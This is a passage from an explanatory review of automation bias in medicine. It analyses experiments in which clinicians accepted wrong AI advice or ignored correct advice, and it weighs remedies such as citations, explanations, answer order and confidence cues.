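In the 171 decisions where only CORA was right, the physicians switched to its answer 110 times, so adoption was 64.3%. In the 48 where only the physician was right, they kept their answer 31 times, so resistance was 64.6%. The formula gives:

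a = 171/736 = 23.2%

b = 48/736 = 6.5%

change = 23.2 × 0.643 − 6.5 × 0.354 ≈ 14.9 − 2.3 = 12.6 points

The real change was 11.8 points. Physicians abandoned a right answer 23 times, but only 17 of those reversals were among the 48 decisions where CORA was wrong. By subtraction, the other six were among the 473 where CORA had given the same right answer as the physician, and they account exactly for the missing 0.8 points. Chanda and colleagues don't explain these six reversals. Perhaps a cited passage confused someone, or someone clicked the wrong option. The six are not commission errors, because the physicians weren't following CORA's answer.

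Part of the improvement could have come from seeing the question a second time, as Chanda and colleagues acknowledge, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. This effect may have been small. In the 44 decisions in the table where the physician and CORA were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt. This is weak evidence, because those physicians had just read a wrong answer and passages chosen to go with it. The study also can't show that CORA was better than looking things up, because no group was given guidelines or a search engine instead.

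If the physicians had copied CORA's answer every time, they would have got 644 decisions right, or 87.5%, compared with the 82.6% they achieved using their own judgement. They kept 31 right answers by rejecting bad advice, but missed 61 chances to correct themselves by rejecting good advice. However, the researchers used only questions for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient, which was fewer than half of the original set. Doctors can't select patients this way, and copying would be a worse policy on questions for which the tool had found little evidence.

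Chanda and colleagues don't think their physicians showed automation bias as researchers usually describe it, which they associate with high adoption and almost no resistance. That standard seems too demanding. The physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA gave a wrong one, and each of those was a commission error, even if the same physicians often resisted.

### When the tool cites its sources

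Citations are supposed to protect against this kind of error by letting the clinician check the answer. In the CORA study they seem to have helped physicians accept good advice and also to have made bad advice more convincing:

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
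| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong and its sources looked irrelevant, the physicians almost always kept their correct answer. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they gave up their own about two-thirds of the time.

It was reasonable for the physicians to be influenced by the citations, because apparent support was a good sign that the answer was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% when they didn't. Overall, the physicians made 93 corrections and 15 harmful reversals when they thought CORA had support, so trusting it usually helped but sometimes did harm. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and that physicians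 often didn't notice the difference.

The study also complicates the idea that automation bias is a failure to check, because it required every physician to judge the sources before giving a final answer. But they checked only against passages that CORA had selected. The researchers had asked them not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other AI tools, any of which might have contradicted CORA.

The drop in resistance from 92% to 35% is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% interval is 79% to 100% without perceived support and 17% to 53% with it. Because these ranges don't overlap, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

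A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers came with convincing citations. The physicians rated the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already unsure of her own answer, or who found CORA's persuasive for some other reason, may have rated the sources more generously. Either would then explain both the generous rating and the change of mind, and the citation might have had little effect. The researchers told physicians to judge the sources separately from whether they believed the answer, but we can't know how well they managed this. To settle the matter, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages at all.

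### Why a better tool's errors can be harder to catch

People adjust how closely they check a tool to how often it fails. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, note that more accurate automation increases automation bias, which makes its remaining failures harder to detect. The formula shows that a better tool can still raise average accuracy a lot while resistance falls sharply.

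This example compares two imaginary tools on 1,000 cases, of which clinicians would get 700 right on their own. It assumes that the tools' errors are unrelated to the clinicians' errors. The adoption and resistance figures are invented, but they move in the direction that the research suggests.

| | Less accurate tool | More accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 80% | 95% |
| Clinician wrong, tool right | 240 | 285 |
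| Clinician right, tool wrong | 140 | 35 |
| Adoption of correct advice | 60% | 80% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 70% | 20% |
| Errors corrected | 144 | 228 |
| Right answers given up | 42 | 28 |
| Cases right with the tool | 802 | 900 |

With the better tool, clinicians catch a far smaller share of the wrong advice that contradicts them, yet they get 98 more cases right. They also give up fewer right answers, because the tool so rarely contradicts one. If resistance fell to zero, they would still get 893 cases right. Resistance affects accuracy only through b, which shrinks as the tool improves, so average accuracy becomes a very poor guide to whether clinicians are still checking its advice.

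For most purposes the better tool in this example is still the one to choose, but its advantage depends on its staying accurate. Suppose it is moved to a hospital with different patients, or goes stale as described earlier, and its accuracy falls to 80% while clinicians trust it as much as before. They would then give up 112 right answers instead of 28 and get 780 cases right, fewer than with the weaker tool, which nobody fully trusted. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns of a similar danger, in which a usually reliable system is used on a kind of case it wasn't built for, wrongly but confidently reports a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives.

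The formula also counts every case equally. Twenty-eight lost diagnoses of a harmless rash matter much less than 28 lost diagnoses of melanoma, and a tool's rare errors may well occur in unusual patients for whom a mistake is serious. To account for this, researchers would have to report adoption and resistance separately for dangerous conditions, which would divide an already small group of cases into smaller ones.

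Most studies don't report either measure. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. Resistance also gets harder to estimate as tools improve, because they give wrong advice less often. On a larger set of questions, CORA scored 93% when it ran on GPT-5, a stronger model than the one the physicians used. At that rate, 736 decisions would include only about 50 wrong answers from CORA, and the physician would have started out right in only some of those cases. To measure resistance precisely, researchers therefore need a very large study or have to plant wrong advice on purpose.

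## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice in experiments?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step, such as routine screening or a biopsy. The AI was a sham, and the researchers set its suggestions so that the first 10 were correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

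| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. In it, Thomas Dratsch says he was surprised that the suggestions affected even these readers.

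The drops are very large, but wrong advice may not explain all of them. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. The run of 10 correct suggestions also gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. A wrong category doesn't always change a patient's care, because some neighbouring BI-RADS categories lead to the same next step.

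A more recent mammography experiment did include unaided readings. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues published it in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes it. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed a cancer in 14 cases. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% alone and 39% with the tool. The same people read the same images both times, so harder cases can't explain the drop.

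By contrast, readers were more accurate with the tool in 14 cases without cancer where it wrongly marked something as suspicious. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. On one of the normal mammograms, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the tool, whose highest score for any region was 35 out of 100. Low scores next to the marks may have reassured readers.

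Chen's team also tracked the readers' eyes. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 unaided, and fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked directly at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

### A trial with planted errors

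Doctors can check the reasons a language model gives with its answer, but may also find them persuasive. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and others tested the effect of wrong answers on 44 physicians in a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, reported in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and later in *NEJM AI*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

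Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged and free of errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

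Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference in the preprint was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

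The 14-point difference understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because it is an average over six cases and both groups had correct advice for three of them. If the whole difference came from the other three, it was about 28 points in those. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the planted errors affected only those physicians, their scores on the three cases fell by about 28/0.7 = 40 points.

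These are rough estimates. A physician who noticed one planted error may have begun to distrust the correct recommendations too, in which case part of the 14 points would reflect under-reliance.

We also can't tell from the trial whether flawed advice is worse than none, because no group worked without AI. The difference between the groups combines any gain from correct advice in one group with any loss from wrong advice in the other. The flawed set of recommendations helped slightly on average if unaided physicians would have scored 70%, but did harm if they would have scored 80%.

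Chen's results show that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. A randomised vignette study by Jabbour and others, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), also found that systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. But neither result shows whether a mixture of right and wrong advice, as in Qazi's trial, does more harm than good.

The trial also included only physicians who had taken the AI course. The 20 hours of training did not stop wrong advice from affecting them, but they may have done even worse without the training.

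### Wrong AI or just wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect in Qazi's trial resembles the effect of any wrong information, including a colleague's. A doctor who reads a confident but mistaken note from a specialist would probably do worse too. The trial can't rule this out because it had no group that read the same wrong text and believed a colleague had written it.

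This objection matters most for choosing a remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, warnings about AI might help. If they respond the same way to any plausible argument, such warnings would probably do less than making the advice more accurate or easier to check. The wrong treatment is equally harmful to the patient whoever suggested it, but a colleague's mistake usually affects only a few patients, while a language model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of clinics.

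Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also propose four zones to guide when clinicians should defer to AI, check it or work with it. The formula in the previous section helps explain why one policy can't suit every task. A clinician who always defers changes their accuracy by a − b, so deferring helps only if the tool would correct the clinician's errors more often than it would replace correct answers with wrong ones. Choosing a zone for a task therefore requires data on how accurate the clinician and the tool each are at it, which a doctor reading a chat tool's confident answer about one patient rarely has.

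Qazi's team still treats the problem as automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested ways to reduce it, although the trial was not a direct reply to the objection.

### Why some studies report much lower rates

Two studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, seem to show far less harm. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. The experts switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one under the AI's influence in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but their overall performance improved with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies of this kind of reversal found rates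 of 6% to 11%.

The rate was lower still in a trial of software for lung pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists read 658 cases both with and without AI, four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it, or about 447 more correct readings. "Strict harm", the paper's term, occurred in only 12 pairs (0.2%).

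Much of the gap between these figures and Dratsch's comes from the denominator. Both pathology studies divide the harmful cases by all cases, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Dratsch's 19.8% refers only to cases with a wrong suggestion. The rate in the CORA study from the previous section also depends on the denominator. Its 17 harmful reversals are 35% of the 48 decisions in which the physician started out right and CORA was wrong, 18% of all 92 decisions with wrong advice, and 2.3% of all 736 decisions.

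The other experiments can be put on the same footing. Multiplying the drop in accuracy on wrong-advice cases by the share of cases with wrong advice gives the loss spread over all cases:

| Experiment | Comparison | Drop when advice was wrong | Cases with wrong advice | Drop over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Right advice | 60 points | 30% | 18 points |
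| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | Right advice | 37 points | 30% | 11 points |
| Qazi's trial | Right advice | About 28 points | 50% | 14 points |
| Chen's study, missed cancers only | No advice | 32 points | 23% | 7 points |
| Chanda and colleagues (CORA) | No advice | 18 points | 12.5% | 2 points |

For Dratsch's very experienced readers, a drop of 37 points becomes 11, which is close to the rates in the older studies. The figures also differ because Dratsch and Qazi compared wrong advice with right advice, so their figures include the loss of the help that right advice would have given. Chen's and Chanda's figures compare wrong advice with no advice, so they exclude that loss.

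But both pathology studies divided by all cases, so the denominator can't explain the roughly thirtyfold gap between their rates. The lung software may have been wrong less often. If it was wrong in 10% of the 5,264 readings, the 12 harmful ones would be about 2% of the wrong-advice cases, and if it was wrong in 2%, they would be about 11%. The tasks also differed. Guo's pathologists chose between categories, such as benign and malignant, while Rosbach's estimated a percentage, where a small shift towards the AI's number can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

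To estimate how much harm a tool's errors will do across all its patients, a hospital needs the rate over all cases, and it should weigh that harm against the errors the tool corrects. If the hospital relies on its doctors to catch the tool's mistakes, it needs the rate in wrong-advice cases. When a tool is rarely wrong, the rate over all readings could be as low as 0.2% even if doctors accepted most of the wrong answers they saw.

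### Does experience protect clinicians?

In most of these experiments, less experienced clinicians followed wrong advice more often. But the groups are small, and experienced clinicians also tend to be more accurate without any advice.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 doctors training as radiologists. Each read 15 invented, text-only breast-imaging cases alongside an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each doctor saw one of them at random. This design removes a weakness of Dratsch's experiment, because the right and wrong advice came with the same cases.

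The ten early-stage residents recommended the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible and in 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% with sensible estimates to 89.3% with wrong ones.

The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. For the wrong estimates, the median rating was 3 among early-stage residents and 1 among advanced ones, so the advanced residents seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But the errors were fairly easy to spot, since the wrong estimates differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points. The advanced residents might also have missed a subtler error.

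*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study, found a similar pattern with real images. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans with and without AI. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone and in only 7 of 30 with the AI. The counts, again out of 30, were 18 and 14 for moderately experienced readers and 19 both times for very experienced readers.

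These false alarms clearly swayed beginners, whereas those in Chen's study did not mislead the readers overall. Dratsch's inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. Beginners may find it harder than experienced readers to dismiss a specific mark on an image. How a tool displays uncertainty may matter too, since Chen's readers could see a low score beside a weak finding.

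A study of autism diagnosis gives the most extreme figure, but it is based on very few decisions. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines behaviours in a child's record that match the criteria for autism and then suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians reviewed four real cases, two of them with the software. When the software suggested the wrong diagnosis, trainees were right 0% of the time and clinicians who had finished their training were right 66.7% of the time. The reported percentages imply that trainees made only four of these decisions and trained clinicians six.

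Overall accuracy in the autism study was 57.1% with the software and 66.7% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trained clinicians did slightly worse when the software was right (56.3%) than when it was wrong. This was probably due to chance or harder cases, since there is no obvious reason correct advice would make them less accurate.

Experience may reduce reliance on AI partly by making clinicians more confident in their own judgment. In Rosbach's study, pathologists who had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A doctor who feels sure after reading the advice may therefore feel sure because of it, so their confidence is poor evidence that they have checked it.

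Even where experience helps, a hospital can't easily use it as a safeguard. Junior doctors often work nights, when fewer senior colleagues are available to notice an error. They are also the doctors decision support could help most when it is right. In Dratsch's experiment, even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the cases in which the advice was wrong.

### Time pressure and partial influence

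The pathologists in Rosbach's study did half of their assessments under a time limit. They didn't give up correct judgements more often under the limit, but when they did, their errors were larger than without it. There were only 38 of these reversals in total, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change in how often they happened. Earlier experiments outside medicine have had mixed results on whether people rely more or less on automation when they have little time.

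Counting reversals also misses cases in which advice moves a clinician only part of the way. For numerical estimates, researchers can measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

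Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's own first estimate. The influence of the AI's estimate grew under time pressure, but the pathologist's own estimate still counted for slightly more. They describe this as anchoring, which means giving too much weight to information because it came first or stood out.

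Giving advice a weight near one half can be reasonable, because the average of two independent, about equally good estimates is usually closer to the truth than either alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, which may be too little. They also cite a study in which general practitioners judging cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way. Moving towards advice becomes a problem when clinicians give a bad estimate as much weight as a good one, and the average weight can't show whether they do.

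### Would clinicians do the same with real patients?

A study with difficult cases will tend to find more commission errors than one with routine cases, because clinicians who can't answer a question alone have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Lyell and Coiera's earlier review also linked automation bias to advice that is hard to check. To separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the advice, researchers need to know how clinicians do on the same cases without the advice, as in Chen's study.

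Wrong advice was also much more common in these experiments than it would be in practice. It made up 30% of Dratsch's main set and half of the cases in Qazi's flawed group, and hospitals would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong so often. Frequent errors increase the total harm in an experiment because participants have more chances to go wrong. But participants may also check the advice more closely than they would with a tool that seldom fails.

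Test sets can also contain far more disease than clinicians see on a normal day. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined how this affects radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using one cancer for every healthy case. Two-thirds of the cases in Chen's test set had cancer. By contrast, Sánchez reports that standard reading in the MASAI screening trial found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in every second or third case will probably search an unmarked image more carefully than one who has seen 100 normal mammograms that day.

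Participants also know that researchers are testing them, so some may check the advice more carefully. Others may take less care because no patient depends on the answer. None of the experiments described here can show which effect is stronger. Sánchez treats findings from simulated reading experiments and from trials that lack a necessary comparison group as grounds for a hypothesis, not as proof.

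*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could learn an AI tool's weaknesses by using it and seeing what happened to their patients. In two experiments, an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment, and physicians decided whom to treat. The treatment worked moderately well, and equally well for both groups, in one experiment and did not work for anyone in the other.

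In both experiments, the physicians had information that contradicted the AI's classification but didn't use it to override the AI. In the second, they didn't realise that the treatment was useless. They would probably learn less from real patients, because the results of a treatment often arrive weeks later and may go to another doctor.

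## What helps clinicians take good advice and reject bad advice?

Tests of any method for reducing automation bias have to include correct advice too, because a warning that made clinicians distrust all of the tool's advice would also deprive them of most of its benefit. Even without a warning, clinicians ignore a good deal of correct advice.

### Doctors who gain little from a good tool

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, a 2023 language model, along with their usual reference sources, and half had only those sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, which was 16 points above the physicians who didn't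 have it (95% interval 2 to 30). Sánchez points out that the trial rules out a large benefit for the physicians but not a modest one.

The scoring partly explains the 16-point gap. Of the 19 points available for each case, 15 were for listing plausible diagnoses and the findings for and against them, two were for the final diagnosis, and two were for the next steps. A language model writes out complete lists every time, whereas a doctor who names the right disease in a few words loses points.

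The gap also doesn't prove that physicians rejected correct advice. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a prompt they had refined beforehand. A physician who typed a short, vague question may have received a worse answer, and so missed the benefit without rejecting correct advice. Goh and colleagues suggest poor prompting as one explanation. Physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted them. As Sánchez notes, the trial tested none of these explanations.

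A similar result occurred in radiology, where the software needs no prompt, so poor prompting can't explain it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of them, but using it did not improve their accuracy on average. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the experiment, attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning they gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved.

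Some of this neglect may occur because the advice is labelled as coming from AI. In two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians with a negative view of AI accepted advice more often when they were told it came from a person.

Goh's group found a clearer benefit in a later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which tested physicians on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 67 senior physicians and 25 residents worked through five complex cases, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone. The paper reports that they also scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. But they spent 119 seconds longer on each case (95% interval 17 to 221), so some of the improvement may have come from thinking for longer. Advice about management may also be easier to accept,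 because a suggestion to arrange a follow-up scan adds to a doctor's plan, while a different diagnosis implies that the doctor was wrong.

### Do clinicians and AI do better together?

Pooled studies mostly find that people do better with AI than without it, but often worse than the AI would do alone. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Gupta doesn't name the analysis or say which tasks it covered, so these figures are only a rough guide.

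A much larger analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI in all fields. People with AI outscored people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (0.18 to 0.52 below).

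AI agents did nearly all the work for this analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the averages are a poor guide to any particular clinic. But Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 in an almost entirely different set of studies, most of which tested older kinds of AI.

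The formula given earlier for the change in accuracy helps explain why teams so often fall short. A clinician with a tool beats the tool alone only if

b × resistance > a × (1 − adoption)

where a is again the share of cases in which only the tool is right and b the share in which only the clinician is right. The left side counts the wrong answers the clinician overrules, and the right side counts the correct advice the clinician rejects. For the more accurate imaginary tool described earlier, a was 28.5% and b was 3.5%. Even clinicians who caught every wrong answer that contradicted them would have to accept at least 88% of the correct advice they disagreed with just to match the tool. As tools improve, b shrinks and this gets harder.

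Even if clinicians using the tool do worse than the tool alone, they may still do much better than they would without it, so the shortfall is a poor reason to withhold it from them. The comparison with the tool alone matters more to a hospital that is considering letting the software decide by itself.

### Who gives an opinion first

A clinician who forms an opinion before seeing the advice can compare the two, and may be less likely to anchor on the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing clinicians the advice before and after they formed their own opinion, using the same six cases and scoring as Goh's diagnostic trial.

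One trial gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions to make it work more like a colleague. It analysed the case, then produced a table showing where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The trial randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis first. The other 43 first answered using their usual references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers.

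Clinicians averaged 75% with references alone, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly more than the clinicians who used it. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

These results don't show that seeing the AI's advice first is safer. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the advice, and GPT-4 did well on these cases, so any arrangement that made physicians copy it more would have raised their scores. With a less accurate tool, the same arrangement could lower them. Jackson and colleagues found only one other study that compared the two orders, and its results also favoured showing the AI's advice first.

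Answering before seeing the AI's opinion did not fully protect physicians from bad advice either. After they saw it, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). The overall effect was positive, but some physicians gave up a better answer they had already recorded.

The AI also anchored on the physicians' diagnoses, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A second opinion that repeats the first adds very little information, but a doctor may still find the agreement reassuring. A simple remedy is to have the software analyze the case before it receives the clinician's answer.

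Recording an answer first takes more time. Physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on each case when the AI came second and 631 seconds when it came first, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew from 57 seconds to 92 and became statistically significant. At 20 patients a day, an extra 92 seconds each would add about half an hour, though few patients are as puzzling as these cases.

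Everett's trial does not establish that the collaborative design produced the benefit, because no group in it used ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit the design because physicians with ordinary GPT-4 had gained almost nothing in Goh's trial. But Everett's physicians were also more familiar with such tools, as only 6 of 70 had never used a language model, compared with 5 of 25 in Goh's GPT-4 group. The gain for those who saw the AI second may also come partly from a second look at the case, the same problem as in the CORA study.

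Recording a first answer also doesn't ensure that clinicians look at the evidence again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some who changed their rating said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. But when residents changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trusting the AI more than their own first judgement.

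### Explanations

An explanation should let a clinician reject advice that rests on bad reasons. Image software might explain its result by highlighting the pixels that most influenced it, and a language model can write out an argument. Of the 13 studies Jackson and colleagues found on how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five showed an improvement, six showed no difference and two showed a decline.

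In the randomised vignette trial by Jabbour and others (2023), one of the studies with no improvement, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not remove that harm. This may be because a highlighted patch on an X-ray shows only which part of the image affected the software's answer. The clinician still has to interpret the patch and judge whether the answer is right.

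Explanations may add little even to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when the software also highlighted the pixels that influenced the prediction, a further increase small enough to be chance.

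The format of an explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026) reports that radiologists did best when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use all the time. A list may look thorough but give the reader few steps to check. But step-by-step reasoning takes longer to read, and it doesn't protect a doctor who skips to the last line.

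Separating correct advice from wrong advice helps explain the mixed results. In two of Jackson's studies, explanations made clinicians accept more correct advice, but in three they made wrong advice more harmful, as convincing citations seemed to do in the CORA study. An experiment whose tool is nearly always right will mostly measure the benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme example because it tested only correct advice, so it could not have detected any harm from wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains when the AI provided explanations, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

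In two other studies in Jackson's review, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing its explanation for wrong advice. Explanations can therefore work as intended, but to know whether its own tool's explanations do, a hospital would have to test them on cases where the tool is wrong.

### Showing how sure the tool is

A tool can display a probability next to its answer, so that clinicians check the doubtful answers more carefully. This works only if the tool is well calibrated, because an overconfident one would lead clinicians to check too little.

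Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested showing clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI reported high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking its advice. In the other, an explanation helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain.

In Rajpurkar's experiment, AI advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and uncertain advice made radiologists less accurate. He proposes having the AI read the cases it is confident about by itself. Clinicians would handle the rest and see its advice only when they were unsure.

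This would save time and spare clinicians a lot of unhelpful advice, but nobody would catch the AI's confident errors. Clinicians who were confident but wrong would also never see the correct advice, so they could not adopt it. This second weakness could be serious, because a doctor who feels certain has no reason to ask for help.

### A warning light built from other models

The most direct test of a countermeasure for language models is the 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups and gave both the same six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The trial admitted only physicians with at least 10 hours of training in using such tools.

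The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also received two cues, which the researchers call nudges:

- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic expectation
- a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light, which was the average of ratings from three language models made by different companies

Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the answers. The nudged group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. Planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the research team's earlier trial, but that trial used a different model.

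The 7.6 points are an average over correct and wrong recommendations, so they can't show whether the nudges also made physicians reject good advice. If the nudges had no effect on the three correct recommendations, they raised scores on the three wrong ones by about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on the wrong recommendations and a loss of 5 on the correct ones would give almost the same average. That loss would matter much more in a clinic, where most recommendations would be correct.

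The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the benchmark figure may have done nothing or even some harm. A high score on exam questions is a reason to trust the tool, and in one study in Jackson's review, clinicians trusted an AI more after seeing its performance figures. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it was the only cue that differed between right and wrong recommendations.

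Errors were easier for the traffic light to catch in the trial than they would be in practice, because the researchers wrote them into the recommendations. Real errors come from a language model, and the models checking its work may make the same ones. Suppose that each of three checking models misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same error only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Suppose instead that 30 of every 100 errors come from a flaw all three share, such as an outdated guideline in their training text. Then at least those 30 will get a green light.

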